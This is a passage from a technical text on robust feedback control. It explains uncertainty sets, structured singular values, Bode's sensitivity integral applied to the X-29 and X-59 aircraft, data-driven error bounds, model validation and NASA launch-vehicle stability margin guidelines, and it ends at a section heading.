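The two errors together are no larger than the load's error alone, but they point in a different direction. An error puts the loop on the edge of instability at 3 rad/s if it equals $-1/T(3j) = 35 + 48j$. The hanging load alone gives $-1 - 100j$, which is larger than this critical error but points 144° away from it. The load and the delay together give about $59 + 80j$, which points in almost exactly the critical direction and has 1.67 times the critical magnitude.

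A failed test means only that some plant with errors of that size would make the loop unstable. The hanging load alone does not, but a designer who relies on this is relying on the phase at 3 rad/s, which is wrong in the model. With the load attached, delays between 0.95 and 1.59 seconds destabilise the loop, but it is stable again from 1.59 to about 1.75 seconds. Testing only with no delay and with a delay of 1.7 seconds would therefore miss the instability.

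As with the faster motor and the late camera, two errors that are harmless separately can do harm together, and test procedures do not always allow for this. Lehtomaki and colleagues quote a US military specification for flight control that called for varying the gain and phase of one feedback path while holding the others at nominal values. They point out that the force a control surface produces depends on the aircraft's altitude and speed, so all the loops change at once in flight.

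### Parametric and structured sets

A designer who knows more about an error than its size can prove more. Suppose the trolley's only uncertainty is the strength of its motor. The uncertainty set is then parametric, meaning that every plant in it has the same equations and only one number varies. The gain margin shows that the loop is stable for any positive strength up to 4 times nominal. If the designer instead represents this uncertainty as a disk of constant radius, the small-gain test guarantees stability only for relative errors up to 0.74, and so for strengths up to 1.74 times nominal, because the disk also includes phase errors that a strong motor does not cause. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems*, a set with an arbitrary $\Delta$ includes models of arbitrarily large order and greatly overestimates a purely parametric uncertainty. Guaranteeing stability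 for every model in such a set is conservative to the extent that some of them could never be the real plant.

However, a designer who replaces a disk with an interval gets a better-looking margin because she has assumed more about the machine. A certificate for motor strengths from zero to 4 does not cover unmodelled dynamics, such as a load swinging on a cable, because changing the motor's strength cannot reproduce them.

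Most machines have several uncertainties of different kinds. Seiler (2019), in *Robust Control*, gives an example with an unstable plant whose pole lies between 0.8 and 1.1 and whose gain lies between 1.7 and 2.6. Its actuator also has an unknown dynamic error of size up to 0.1. The standard approach puts everything known into one block, $N$, and the unknowns, scaled so that each has size at most one, into a second block, $\Delta$. This second block is a matrix with the errors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The structure of the uncertainty consists of these zeros and the requirement that some entries be real numbers.

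The structured singular value, $\mu$, measures how close such a system is to instability at a given frequency:

$$\mu(N) = \frac{1}{\min\{\, \text{size of } \Delta \; : \; \Delta \text{ has the stated structure and } \det(I - N\Delta) = 0 \,\}}.$$

The determinant is zero when some signal can sustain itself round the loop. If $\mu$ is below one at every frequency, no permitted combination of errors can make the determinant zero, so the loop is stable for the whole set. With a single unknown $\Delta$ of arbitrary phase, $\mu$ equals $|WT|$ and the condition reduces to the small-gain test.

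$\mu$ works well for the spinning satellite, which passed every test of one actuator at a time. With gain errors of $+r$ and $-r$, the satellite's stability condition becomes $1 - 101r^2 > 0$, which fails at $r = 1/\sqrt{101}$. No pair with a smaller maximum error destabilises it, so $\mu$ at zero frequency is about 10 when errors are measured as fractions of nominal gain.

Real aircraft data show the same benefit. Burken (1992), in *Flight-Determined Stability Analysis of Multiple-Input-Multiple-Output Control Systems*, calculated margins from flight measurements of roll and yaw control on the X-29A, an experimental NASA aircraft. The paper compares these margins with predictions from ordinary singular values, which ignore structure, and from structured singular values. Burken reports that ordinary singular values can give conservative margins and that adding the structure reduces the conservatism.

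$\mu$ is difficult to compute, so software generally calculates upper and lower bounds on it. An upper bound below one certifies that the loop is robust, and a lower bound comes with a specific combination of errors that makes the loop unstable. If the lower bound is below one and the upper bound is above it, robustness remains undecided. A program that checks only a grid of frequencies can also miss a narrow peak between two of them. The hanging load's error exceeds the trolley's tolerance only between about 2.98 and 3.02 rad/s, so a grid with neighbouring points at 2.95 and 3.05 would miss the violation. Seiler notes that in 2016 MATLAB, which many control engineers use, gained a method for computing $\mu$ without a grid.

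Both tests so far assume linear components whose properties do not change with time. A motor that reaches its maximum force is not linear. Integral quadratic constraints, or IQCs, bring such components into the proof by describing each one with an inequality that its input $v$ and output $w$ always satisfy. For an unknown $\Delta$ with a gain of at most one, the inequality is

$$\int \left( |v|^2 - |w|^2 \right) dt \geq 0,$$

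which means that no more energy comes out than went in. For a motor whose force follows the command up to a limit, $w$ always lies between zero and $v$, so $w(v-w) \geq 0$ at every instant. A computer then searches for an energy-like function of the state that, together with these inequalities, proves a bound on the whole system. Many older stability tests turn out to be special cases with a particular choice of inequality.

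A proof of this kind uses nothing about the component except the inequality, so it covers every component that satisfies it, including ones that behave nothing like a saturating motor. A poor choice of inequality therefore makes the result very conservative. A failed search is inconclusive, because a different inequality might have worked.

The method is also slower. Seiler's worked example is a two-joint robot arm that follows a set path while disturbances push on it and the second joint has a dynamic error of size up to 0.8. Linearising the arm along its path gives a four-state model, and computing a guaranteed bound on where the arm ends up took 102 seconds. A designer can wait that long, but the usual energy-like function has $n(n+1)/2$ unknown coefficients for a model with $n$ states, which is 10 for this arm and 5,050 for 100 states.

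### Why the set cannot be enlarged at will

The hanging load falls outside the certified set, so the obvious repair is to enlarge the set. To allow for an error of 100 at 3 rad/s, $|T|$ must stay below 0.01 there, and the simplest way to achieve this is to lower the controller gain from 0.5 to 0.29. The loop then passes the small-gain test with the load attached, with or without the 1.26-second delay. The loop gain at the resonance is now just under one, so the phase there no longer affects stability.

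Performance again gets worse. The crossover frequency falls from 0.42 to 0.27 rad/s. When the track sways at 0.1 rad/s, 35% of the movement reaches the load, up from 21%.

A general inequality lies behind this example. Suppose the designer wants $|S|$ to stay below $1/|W_1|$ for every plant in the set, where a large $W_1$ means that she wants strong suppression of disturbances. The exact condition for this is

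$$|W_1S| + |WT| < 1 \quad \text{at every frequency.}$$

Because $S + T = 1$, the sizes of $S$ and $T$ add up to at least one. The left side is therefore at least the smaller of $|W_1|$ and $|W|$, so the inequality can hold only if at least one of them is below one. At a frequency where the model may be wrong by 100% or more, the designer cannot guarantee any reduction of disturbances.

The limit is stricter for an unstable plant. If the error could reach 100% at every frequency, the set would include a plant whose actuator has no effect, and no controller could stabilise it. The certificate therefore depends on the assumption that the model is roughly right at the frequencies where the controller stabilises the plant.

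How much is left within that range depends on a theorem that Hendrik Bode published in 1945. If the loop gain falls off at least as fast as $1/\omega^2$ at high frequencies and the closed loop is stable, then

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\, d\omega = \pi \sum_k \operatorname{Re}(p_k),$$

where the $p_k$ are the unstable poles of $L$, the roots that make it grow without feedback. $\ln|S|$ is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. For a stable plant the sum is zero, so the reduction and the amplification cancel exactly. For an unstable plant the amplification must exceed the reduction, and the excess grows with the speed of the instability.

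Amplification also reduces robustness, since $1/|S|$ is the distance from the Nyquist curve to $-1$. The linear-quadratic regulator can keep $|S|$ from ever exceeding one because its loop gain falls off only as $1/\omega$. Lehtomaki and colleagues observe that the gain of physical systems always falls off with at least two poles, so a real actuator removes part of the regulator's guarantee.

### Stein and the X-29

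*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 1989), a lecture to a conference of control engineers, was about Bode's integral. Gunter Stein, who worked on industrial control at Honeywell and taught at MIT, complained that the profession had come to value abstract mathematics over physical consequences. He illustrated the danger with Chernobyl and the crash of a Gripen fighter prototype.

Stein (2003) calls the integral of $\ln|S|$ "dirt" and likens the designer to a ditch digger, because lowering $|S|$ at low frequencies, where good performance is wanted, raises it at other frequencies. This is true of every controller, however it was designed. It should therefore also hold for a smooth neural policy, at least for small movements about a steady condition, where the policy behaves like a linear controller. Seiler lists the effect of such limits on controllers trained by reinforcement learning as a question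 for future work.

Stein argues that the integral matters in practice because a real loop stays close to its design only up to a finite frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth, $\Omega_a$. This is roughly the frequency up to which $|W|$ stays well below one. The increase in sensitivity that the integral requires must all fit below $\Omega_a$. Some theorists had argued that the integral hardly matters, because the designer can spread this increase arbitrarily thinly over an infinite range of high frequencies. Stein replies that even a small increase spread this way requires the loop gain to follow a precise curve over a wide range, and that vibration modes, actuator limits and computer sampling make every physical system too unpredictable at high frequencies for that.

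Balancing a stick on one hand shows the effect. A stick of length $\ell$ with its mass at the top has an unstable pole at $p = \sqrt{g/\ell}$, so shorter sticks fall faster. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 rad/s. If $|S|$ is as flat as possible from zero up to the available bandwidth $\Omega_a$, its value there is $e^{\pi p/\Omega_a}$. With $\Omega_a = 12.5$ rad/s, this gives 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.2 for a 30-centimetre stick and 12 for a 10-centimetre stick. For the 10-centimetre stick, the Nyquist curve passes within about 0.08 of $-1$, and a very small slip of the hand is enough to lose the stick.

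Stabilising the X-29 was much like balancing a stick a foot long. Its wings swept forward, and its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds to improve efficiency. At subsonic speeds the lift acts further forward, which made the aircraft severely unstable, with a pole at $+6$ rad/s in some conditions. Several teams designed controllers with modern optimisation methods, but none could reach the military margins of 6 dB and 45°, and they argued for years about what the others were doing wrong.

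Stein's calculation needs only three numbers: $p = 6$, an available bandwidth of $\Omega_a = 40$ rad/s, and good performance up to $\Omega_1 = 3$ rad/s. He assumes that $|S|$ rises in proportion to frequency up to $\Omega_1$, stays level at its peak $M_s$ up to $\Omega_a$, and is one above that. Bode's integral becomes

$$\Omega_1(\ln M_s - 1) + (\Omega_a - \Omega_1)\ln M_s = \pi p, \qquad M_s = \exp\left(\frac{\pi p + \Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\right).$$

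The exponent is $(18.85 + 3)/40 = 0.55$, which gives $M_s \approx 1.73$ (Stein reads 1.75 from his graph). This peak guarantees a phase margin of only 34°, and the best that his idealised loop achieved was 35°. To guarantee 45°, the peak would have to fall to 1.31. With the same pole and performance, that would require an available bandwidth of about 82 rad/s, twice what the aircraft had. Nearly all of the difficulty comes from the unstable pole, without which the same formula gives a peak of 1.08.

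Further design work could not have closed that gap, and according to Stein the X-29 flew only because it received special relief from the specification. NASA then measured its margins in flight. Stein took a rule of thumb from the episode that available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, whereas in the X-29 it was less than seven times.

### The X-59 and the limits of the method

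In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer revisited this calculation for NASA because a newer aircraft had run into the same problem. He rebuilt six published linear models of the X-29 and confirmed Stein's general conclusion. For one model, which had an unstable pole at 3.0517 rad/s, he integrated $\ln|S|$ numerically and got $3.0517\pi$, as the theorem requires.

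Grauer disagrees with Stein's attribution of the 40 rad/s to fuselage bending and the computer's sampling rate. The first bending modes started at about 70 rad/s, and the sampling was fast enough not to be the limit. In the model he analyzed, the main restriction was an actuator pole at 20.2 rad/s. With that actuator and the basic controller, the available bandwidth was about 25 rad/s. Adding the sensor and the filters reduced it to 16, and a phase-lead compensator raised it to 40. So the available bandwidth depends partly on the controller, whereas Stein had treated it as a property of the hardware alone. An engineer who did the calculation early on, with only the actuator data, would probably have used 20 rad/s and been too pessimistic.

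Grauer's figures also weaken the inference from a high peak in $|S|$ to a failed specification. The formula gives the smallest margins consistent with a given peak, and the actual margins can be larger. His model of the X-29 at Mach 0.7 has a peak of 1.8, slightly above Stein's figure, and a phase margin of 45.0°. At Mach 0.9 and 8,000 feet, where the pole is at 5.1 rad/s, the peak is 2.7, the gain margin is 5.0 dB and the phase margin is 35°, so the aircraft fell short of both requirements there.

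The newer aircraft is the X-59, which NASA and Lockheed Martin are developing to fly supersonically with a quieter boom. At worst, its unstable pole is at about 3.1 rad/s, half that of the X-29. Control is not much easier, though, because its structural modes also start at about half the frequency, around 33 rad/s, which rules out the compensator that helped the X-29. As the simulations became more detailed, the engineers found the standard military margins hard to meet in parts of the flight envelope. Those margins have to cover a military aircraft over its whole service life, so the engineers worked out lower requirements to suit the X-59 and its mission.

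Stein's formula was too optimistic when Grauer applied it to the X-59, using an available bandwidth of 25 rad/s based on the aircraft's hardware. He compared its prediction with linear models at 203 flight conditions, including the most unstable ones, and most had higher peaks than predicted. Computing the margins directly from the same models gave a better picture than the peaks alone. The contours of the smallest margins over the flight envelope run from 5 to 11 dB and from 30° to 45°, which he judged acceptable. Grauer concludes that the integral gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits, and that engineers should still compute margins from detailed models and run randomised simulations.

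Relaxing a margin requirement shrinks the set of plants that engineers must show to be stable. Cutting it from 6 dB to 5 dB lowers the gain error the design must tolerate from a factor of 2 to 1.78. Lowering the requirements for the X-29 and the X-59 did not make either aircraft more predictable. A lower requirement is reasonable if the engineers have measured their one research aircraft well enough to know it better than a specification writer can know a whole fleet.

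## How the size of the model error is estimated and checked

The designer can use measurements to estimate $W$, the bound on how wrong her model may be at each frequency. She excites the plant with test inputs, fits a model to the recorded inputs and outputs (system identification), and then bounds the remaining difference between the model and the plant. Fitting the model is routine, but bounding the difference is harder because she can compare the model only with recorded data, while the certificate must also hold for movements she never recorded.

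### Errors that shrink with data and errors that do not

Suppose she wants to measure the strength of the trolley's motor, which is exactly 1 in the units of her model. She commands a sine wave at 1 rad/s, measures how far the trolley travels and divides by the distance the model predicts. Camera noise gives each run a random error of about 10%. The average of 100 runs has an error of about 1%, and the average of 10,000 runs about 0.1%, because the random error in the average of $N$ runs shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

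Suppose the camera now tracks the load hanging from the trolley, but her model still leaves out the swinging. Away from its resonance at 3 rad/s, the load moves about $9/(9-\omega^2)$ times as far as the trolley, so the test gives a motor strength of 1.125 at 1 rad/s and 1.8 at 2 rad/s. More runs narrow the error bar but don't correct the estimate. After 10,000 runs at 1 rad/s, she would report a strength of 1.125, give or take 0.002, when the true value is 1.

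Statisticians call such a model misspecified, meaning that no choice of its parameters reproduces the plant. An error bar from a standard fit describes only the noise, because the fit assumes that the model's structure is right. Tests at several frequencies would have exposed the problem here, since their results disagree, but fixing it requires a different model.

### What a finite amount of data can guarantee

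Much of the classical theory of identification describes what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity. A certificate needs a bound for the data actually in hand. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, derived one for plants of the form

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,$$

where the state $x_t$ has $n$ entries, the command $u_t$ has $p$ entries, $w_t$ is random noise, and nobody knows the matrices $A$ and $B$. They call their method coarse-ID control. It fits a rough model, bounds the distance between that model and the truth, and designs a controller that works for every plant within that distance.

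The data come from $N$ separate experiments, each of which starts at rest and applies random commands for $T$ steps. The analysis keeps only the last step of each experiment, because successive steps within a run depend on one another and make the statistics much harder. Least squares then gives estimates $\hat A$ and $\hat B$. If $N \geq 8(n+p) + 16\log(4/\delta)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

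$$\|\hat B - B\| \;\leq\; 16\,\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_u}\sqrt{\frac{(n+2p)\log(36/\delta)}{N}},$$

and a similar bound holds for $\hat A$ at the same time. Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_u$ are the standard deviations of the noise and of the test commands. Quadrupling the number of experiments halves the bound, and so does doubling the strength of the commands. In the bound for $\hat A$, a measure of how strongly the tests move the least responsive direction of the state takes the place of $\sigma_u$, so a mode that the tests barely excite makes the bound loose.

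In *Coarse-ID Control*, Benjamin Recht, one of the collaborators, illustrates the method with what he calls a "very fake" data centre. It has three server racks in a row, each with its own cooler. At every step, a rack's temperature rises by 1% of its own value and 1% of each neighbour's, so the diagonal entries of $A$ are 1.01 and the entries linking neighbours are 0.01. Each cooler acts only on its own rack, so $B$ is the identity matrix.

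Because the diagonal entries of $A$ exceed one, the racks heat up exponentially if they are not cooled. A model fitted to a small sample could easily put one of those entries below one, wrongly implying that the rack cools by itself. The example's cost function weights cooling a thousand times as heavily as temperature error, so a controller designed from that model would hardly cool the rack, and the rack would overheat.

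With $n = p = 3$ and a confidence of 95%, the theorem applies from 119 experiments onwards. If the test commands are no stronger than the noise, the guaranteed error in $B$ at that point is about 11, which is useless for a matrix of size 1. Getting it down to 0.1 takes about 1.5 million experiments, or about 15,000 if the commands are ten times as strong as the noise. The theorem shows how the error scales, but its constants are far too cautious to design with. (The bound for $\hat A$ also contains the true $A$ and $B$, so nobody could evaluate it anyway, and Dean and colleagues give a second version that uses only data.)

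For practical work, Recht recommends the bootstrap to readers who "smartly don't trust theory bounds". The designer simulates many new data sets from the fitted model, fits a model to each, and uses the scatter of those fits to estimate the likely error of the original model. This gives much tighter uncertainty sets than the theory bounds do. But the simulated data come from a linear model of the chosen size, so the scatter reflects only noise and does not show whether the model's structure is wrong.

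The last step is to solve a robust version of the linear-quadratic regulator problem using the two error bounds. Dean and colleagues show that the resulting controller stabilises every plant within the bounds and that, once $N$ is large enough, its cost exceeds the best possible cost by a fraction that shrinks as $\sqrt{(n+p)\log(1/\delta)/N}$. In Recht's simulations of the data centre, controllers designed as if the fitted model were exact often failed to stabilise the true system. He also remarks that designing controllers this way seems to work quite well in industry, but that nobody has found good conditions under which it is safe.

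This is about the strongest link available between data and certificate. For a plant of the assumed kind, a theorem with a stated chance of failure replaces the judgement that the plant lies in the set. We must still assume that the plant is linear and does not change over time, that it has $n$ states, all measured by the sensors, and that the noise is independent and Gaussian. The trolley with the hanging load has two more states than the trolley without it, so a bound computed for the smaller model does not cover how the load will swing.

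Ho, Le and colleagues (2021) point out in *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* that there are few general methods for identifying nonlinear systems to a guaranteed precision. Even for simple linear systems, the problem can be NP-hard (in practice, intractable at large sizes) if the noise is adversarial instead of random. Their algorithm skips identification. It starts from a large set of candidate models, controls the plant as if one of them were true, and switches to another when incoming data are inconsistent with it. They prove a limit on the total number of time steps at which the plant violates its requirements. In 900 simulated versions of a cart-and-pole task, the method did only slightly worse than a controller given the true model. The proof still assumes that the original set contains the true model, and the limit on violations grows with the size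 of the set.

### When a small error is expensive

How accurate a model has to be depends on the controller that will use it. In Doyle's counterexample, a gain error of a few per cent was enough to destabilise an optimal controller. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* works out how much data such a design demands. For a single unknown parameter, the main result is that no method of turning data into a linear controller can guarantee an average excess cost below

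$$\frac{1}{4N}\cdot\frac{H}{I}$$

for every plant close to the one under study, provided that $N$ is large enough. $H$ measures how steeply the cost rises when the designer gets the parameter wrong, and $I$, the Fisher information, measures how much one experiment reveals about it. The bound applies equally to reinforcement learning, including policies that take a long history of measurements as input.

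In a discrete-time plant modelled on Doyle's, the unknown parameter is the actuator's strength, and a number $\sigma$ sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. For small $\sigma$, the sensitivity $H$ is about $2048\,\sigma^{-3/2}$, while the information per experiment approaches a constant. Making $\sigma$ a hundred times smaller therefore multiplies the number of experiments needed by a thousand. A better sensor makes the controller harder to learn because, when sensing is accurate and effort is lightly penalized, the optimal controller's commands are so aggressive that the closed loop is barely stable.

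The tests also have to excite the plant in ways that reveal the parameters the controller depends on. If the plant already runs under a nearly optimal controller, its data may contain no information about one of these parameters. The remedy is to add random probing to the commands. In one of the paper's examples, probing with a hundred times the amplitude of the disturbance raises the Fisher information roughly 950-fold. Few operators would allow probing that large on a working machine, and according to the paper, limits on actuators and energy typically rule out large probing signals.

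All of this assumes that the model has the right structure, but the paper's last example drops that assumption. The command acts on the two states with strengths $(\theta, 1)$, but the designer believes that they are $(\theta, 1+\varepsilon)$ and uses the data only to estimate $\theta$. Even when she has enough data to estimate $\theta$ exactly, an excess cost proportional to $\varepsilon^2 H$ remains. It does not depend on $N$, so more experiments will not reduce it. Because of the factor $H$, the same error adds more excess cost in a more fragile design. If $\sigma$ falls by a factor of a hundred, the excess cost from a 1% error in the second strength rises by a factor of about a thousand, at least while the error is small enough for the approximation to hold.

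### Checking a set against data

The estimate of $\theta$ does not reveal that mistake, but the model's prediction errors might, because part of them would follow the command. Model validation makes this check systematic. Given an uncertainty set, a bound on the noise and a record of inputs and outputs, it tests whether some plant in the set, with some noise within the bound, could have produced exactly that record. Smith and Doyle posed the question for robust control in *Model Validation: A Connection Between Robust Control and Identification* (1992), and Poolla and colleagues treated it for time-domain records in *A Time-Domain Approach to Model Validation* (1994). *Probabilistic Model Validation for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2014) cites both.

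If no model in the set, with noise inside the assumed bound, could have produced the recorded data, then the set or the noise bound is too small, and no probabilistic argument can change that. Passing this test shows much less, only that the data don't rule the model out, so "validation" is an unfortunate name for it. *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification* (Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan, 2025) instead follows Karl Popper and calls such a model "unfalsified". The paper computes the smallest uncertainty that could explain a given record and proves that adding data can never reduce it.

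As data accumulate, the statistical error bar on a model parameter shrinks, but the smallest uncertainty needed to explain the data grows. The error bar measures how precisely the parameter is known, assuming the model is right, while the smallest uncertainty measures the worst disagreement so far between the model and the plant. A robustness certificate depends on that disagreement, and the next test may always produce a larger one.

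Engineers can also use the check to build the set, by including every model that passes it. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data* (2026) does this for linear plants and then designs one controller for all the models in the set. Suppose, for example, that three runs of the trolley give motor strengths of 1.02, 0.98 and 1.04, and that the designer believes no measurement is off by more than 0.05. The strengths consistent with all three runs lie between 0.99 and 1.03. If the measurements can in fact be off by 0.08, the true strength may well be 1.05, which is outside her set, and the three runs would not reveal the mistake. A fourth reading of 1.10 would have revealed it, because no strength would be consistent with all four readings.

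*Data-driven synthesis of Robust Invariant Sets and Controllers* (2021) acknowledges that one of its assumptions cannot be verified directly from data, so its guarantees for the real plant hold only "in theory". It suggests testing the invariant set on a second data record that was not used to build it. This is good practice, but the test can reveal only errors that the inputs in that record bring out.

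The trolley shows how badly this can go. The camera has a delay of 1.26 seconds and tracks the hanging load. The designer tests the plant without feedback, using slow sine waves. She notices the delay and adds it to her nominal model, but she doesn't notice the swinging. The largest relative error she finds depends on how fast she tests:

| Fastest test (rad/s) | Largest relative error found |
|---|---|
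| 0.5 | 3% |
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 10,000% |

Suppose she stops at 1 rad/s, more than twice the crossover frequency, and allows for a 15% error at every frequency to be safe. With the delay in the model, the loop tolerates about 18% at its most sensitive frequency, so the controller passes the small-gain test for her whole set. All her records are consistent with that set. But this combination of load and delay was unstable in the previous section, and the load starts to swing at 3 rad/s as soon as she closes the loop.

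A more careful designer would let $W$ grow with frequency, as engineers usually do, because they expect models to be less accurate at high frequencies. That would be wise, but above 1 rad/s she would have to base the shape of $W$ on her experience with similar machines, and nobody would set it to 10,000% without a particular resonance in mind. A better remedy is to test the machine with a sharp shove, which contains high frequencies as well as low ones and would have made the load swing visibly.

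### Certifying a margin while the machine runs

If tests before deployment cannot cover everything, the machine can keep collecting evidence in use. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) proposes a way to do this for controllers that use a barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive while the machine is safe. At each step the controller predicts the next value of $h$ from its model and adjusts the command until the prediction, minus a margin $c$, is high enough. This margin allows for error in the predicted $h$ and is unrelated to gain or phase margins. If $c$ is too small, model errors can carry the machine out of the safe region, and if it is too large, the machine becomes slow and overly conservative.

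After each step, the controller can measure how far the true $h$ fell below the prediction. To test whether a candidate margin is big enough, it collects evidence against the hypothesis that the shortfall exceeds the margin with probability at least $\alpha$ at every step. A number called an e-value measures this evidence and starts at 1. In the paper's introductory example, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and each step multiplies the e-value by 1.05 if the shortfall stays within the margin and by 0.55 if it doesn't. The controller accepts the margin when the e-value reaches 20, which takes 62 good steps in a row, and one bad step undoes about 12 good ones.

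If the pessimistic hypothesis is true, the number cannot grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This bound covers all steps together, so the controller can check the number after every step. With an ordinary significance test, checking that often and stopping at the first favourable result produces errors far more often than the stated rate. The bound also holds even if the steps are dependent or their distribution changes, which suits feedback, where each command affects the next measurement.

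However, the evidence establishes only that an accepted margin had an acceptable risk at some moment in the past, and the robot may since have driven into a different part of the maze. To use the margin now, Trakas and colleagues assume that the designer already knows a fallback margin that is always large enough and always leaves a feasible command. They also assume that she knows how fast the risk can rise as the state, the command and the distribution of disturbances change. The method therefore begins with a trusted bound on the model error, as robust control always has, and uses data to find out when a smaller one is enough.

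They tested it on a simulated wheeled robot in a maze, with 200 runs per setting and a permitted risk of 30% per step. In the best variant, the average margin was about half the fallback, and the robot finished in 51.3 seconds instead of 54.4. The risk of the chosen margin did not exceed the limit in any of the 200 runs, whereas two existing methods that control only the long-run average exceeded it in 65.5% and 99.5% of their runs. But the gain depended almost entirely on how tightly the designer could bound changes in risk. With the crudest bounds, the average margin was 97% of the fallback, and the robot saved no time.

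The permitted risk of 30% per step is the risk that $h$ falls faster than the barrier condition allows, and most such steps do not end in a collision. However, the proven upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe region is weak. With that experiment's settings, it reaches 100% five steps after a certificate first becomes possible, and from then on the bound gives no assurance about the whole trajectory.

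### Where NASA's margins come from

Engineers who certify rockets mostly do none of this. They compute gain and phase margins and compare them with customary values. Dennehy, VanZwieten and Wall (2022), in *Treatment of Launch Vehicle Flight Control Stability Margin Reductions for Crewed Missions*, set out these values for the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which had looked into rockets that fell short of them. NASA's *Launch Vehicle Flight Control Stability Margin Reduction Considerations* (2022), a one-page bulletin from the same centre, gives the same numbers:

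| Part of the vehicle's motion | Undispersed | Dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid body | 6 dB and 30° | 3 dB and 20° |
| Bending mode held at low loop gain | 12 dB | 6 dB |
| Bending mode that relies on its phase | 45° | 30° |

Undispersed margins use the best estimate of every parameter. For dispersed margins, engineers vary the parameters over their assumed ranges and recompute the margins. The last row would apply to a mode like the trolley's hanging load, whose loop gain is above one but whose phase keeps the Nyquist curve away from $-1$. NASA accepts relying on phase in this way only for well-characterised, low-frequency modes, which is sensible given how the camera delay affected the trolley.

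As an uncertainty set, the 6 dB and 30° margins allow the plant to respond twice as strongly as the model at the frequencies where the loop is most sensitive, or to have a phase error there equivalent to a relative error of about 52%. Dennehy and colleagues justify these numbers as "consistent with crewed spaceflight heritage and industry standards", not by comparing many rockets with their models. The guidelines "do not take into consideration system models", so the target is the same whether engineers have thoroughly measured a rocket's actuators and bending modes or guessed at them.

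The margin figures are also less binding than they look. NASA had no standard for launch vehicle flight control. The centre published a best-practice assessment in 2007, and the Commercial Crew Program, under which companies carry astronauts for NASA, adopted its margins as guidelines. Dennehy and colleagues found that the programme did not firmly require them and gave no guidance on what to do when a vehicle fell short. They recommended that NASA write a standard.

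Engineers account for measured error through the dispersions. To vary the frequency and damping of a bending mode, they need a range for each, which a ground test can narrow. If the known parameter errors reduce the gain margin from 6 dB to 3 dB, the guideline accepts this but requires the last 3 dB to remain, to cover errors that nobody has put in the model. Dennehy and colleagues say that stress tests cannot exercise "unknown unknowns" and that margins guard against unforeseen conditions. The part of the margin that the dispersions use up can therefore rest on data about the particular rocket, but custom sets the size of the part held in reserve, because an effect can't be measured before someone has thought of it. The custom has some evidence behind it, since undispersed phase margins for the rigid body have stayed at 30° or more throughout NASA's history of crewed launches, although that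 record does not show whether 25° would also have been enough.

### What a shortfall calls for

The centre's study concentrated on slosh, the movement of liquid propellant in a tank. The moving liquid pushes on the rocket much as the hanging load pulls on the trolley, and engineers commonly model it as a pendulum or a mass on a spring. Slosh dies away very slowly in a bare tank, so tanks usually contain baffles to damp it. An early uncrewed version of a Saturn upper stage had low and even negative slosh margins, and engineers added baffles before anyone flew on it. Dennehy and colleagues say crewed launch vehicles have never flown with negative slosh margins.

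A design that misses the guidelines can still be acceptable, but the guidelines then recommend considerably more analysis. The engineers should first explain the behaviour with the simplest physical model that reproduces it, particularly if rules of thumb, linear analysis, simulations and flight data disagree. Then they vary the parameters to see which ones matter, and simulate harsh cases, such as starting with the propellant already sloshing or commanding sudden back-and-forth attitude changes of up to 3°. These simulations show whether an instability would break something or only produce a small, steady wobble. The engineers also have to look for controller settings that would recover the margin, and show what the vehicle would lose by using them.

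The study gives a good reason to begin with the physics. An old rule identifies a "danger zone" in a rocket with one tank, where slosh tends to destabilise the controller. With two tanks, each can lie outside its own danger zone while the two together are unstable. A designer who checked the tanks separately would miss this instability, however precisely she knew each tank's parameters.

Dennehy and colleagues treat phase margins below 30° similarly. They list well-characterised actuator lags and laboratory-tested avionics delays among the facts that could ease concern. Measurement partly replaces custom here, because a team that knows its delays to within a few milliseconds needs less phase margin to cover unknown ones. But Dennehy and colleagues also note that 30° is already lower than the margins customary for crewed aircraft, and that a rigid-body instability would be catastrophic.

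### What a successful flight confirms

Dennehy and colleagues write that flight experience "raises confidence, but does not necessarily validate models or stability margins", and they find flight data typically inconclusive on slosh margins in particular. A rocket could therefore fly ten times without trouble and still not have shown that its margins were adequate.

Their reasons also explain why the designer's slow sine waves misled her. A normal flight may never disturb the propellant enough to start it sloshing, so the absence of slosh in the data is "not a positive test for vehicle robustness". Even an unstable mode may grow too slowly to notice. The trolley's oscillation took about 70 seconds to double, so a one-minute test could easily have ended before anyone saw it. Friction in the engine's steering actuators can also hide a small oscillation until it becomes large enough to move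 them. Engineers would have to shake the rocket deliberately for a very long time to measure the gain and phase margins of slosh in flight, and they rarely have the opportunity.

NASA's bulletin says that engineers may consider lower margins after a successful flight demonstration and an analysis using test-validated models. Dennehy and colleagues similarly require post-flight analysis to have validated the specific models on which the reduced margin depends, but they add that flight data may contribute very little for slosh. A run of successful launches is therefore a weak argument for a lower slosh margin unless something on those flights made the propellant move.

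## Conditions that a margin takes for granted

A margin based on careful measurements can still be misleading, because it also depends on assumptions that its value does not show. The calculation assumes that the model has the right order, the loop is linear, neither the plant nor the controller changes with time, and the computer runs exactly the controller the engineer designed.

### Model order and the Rohrs counterexample

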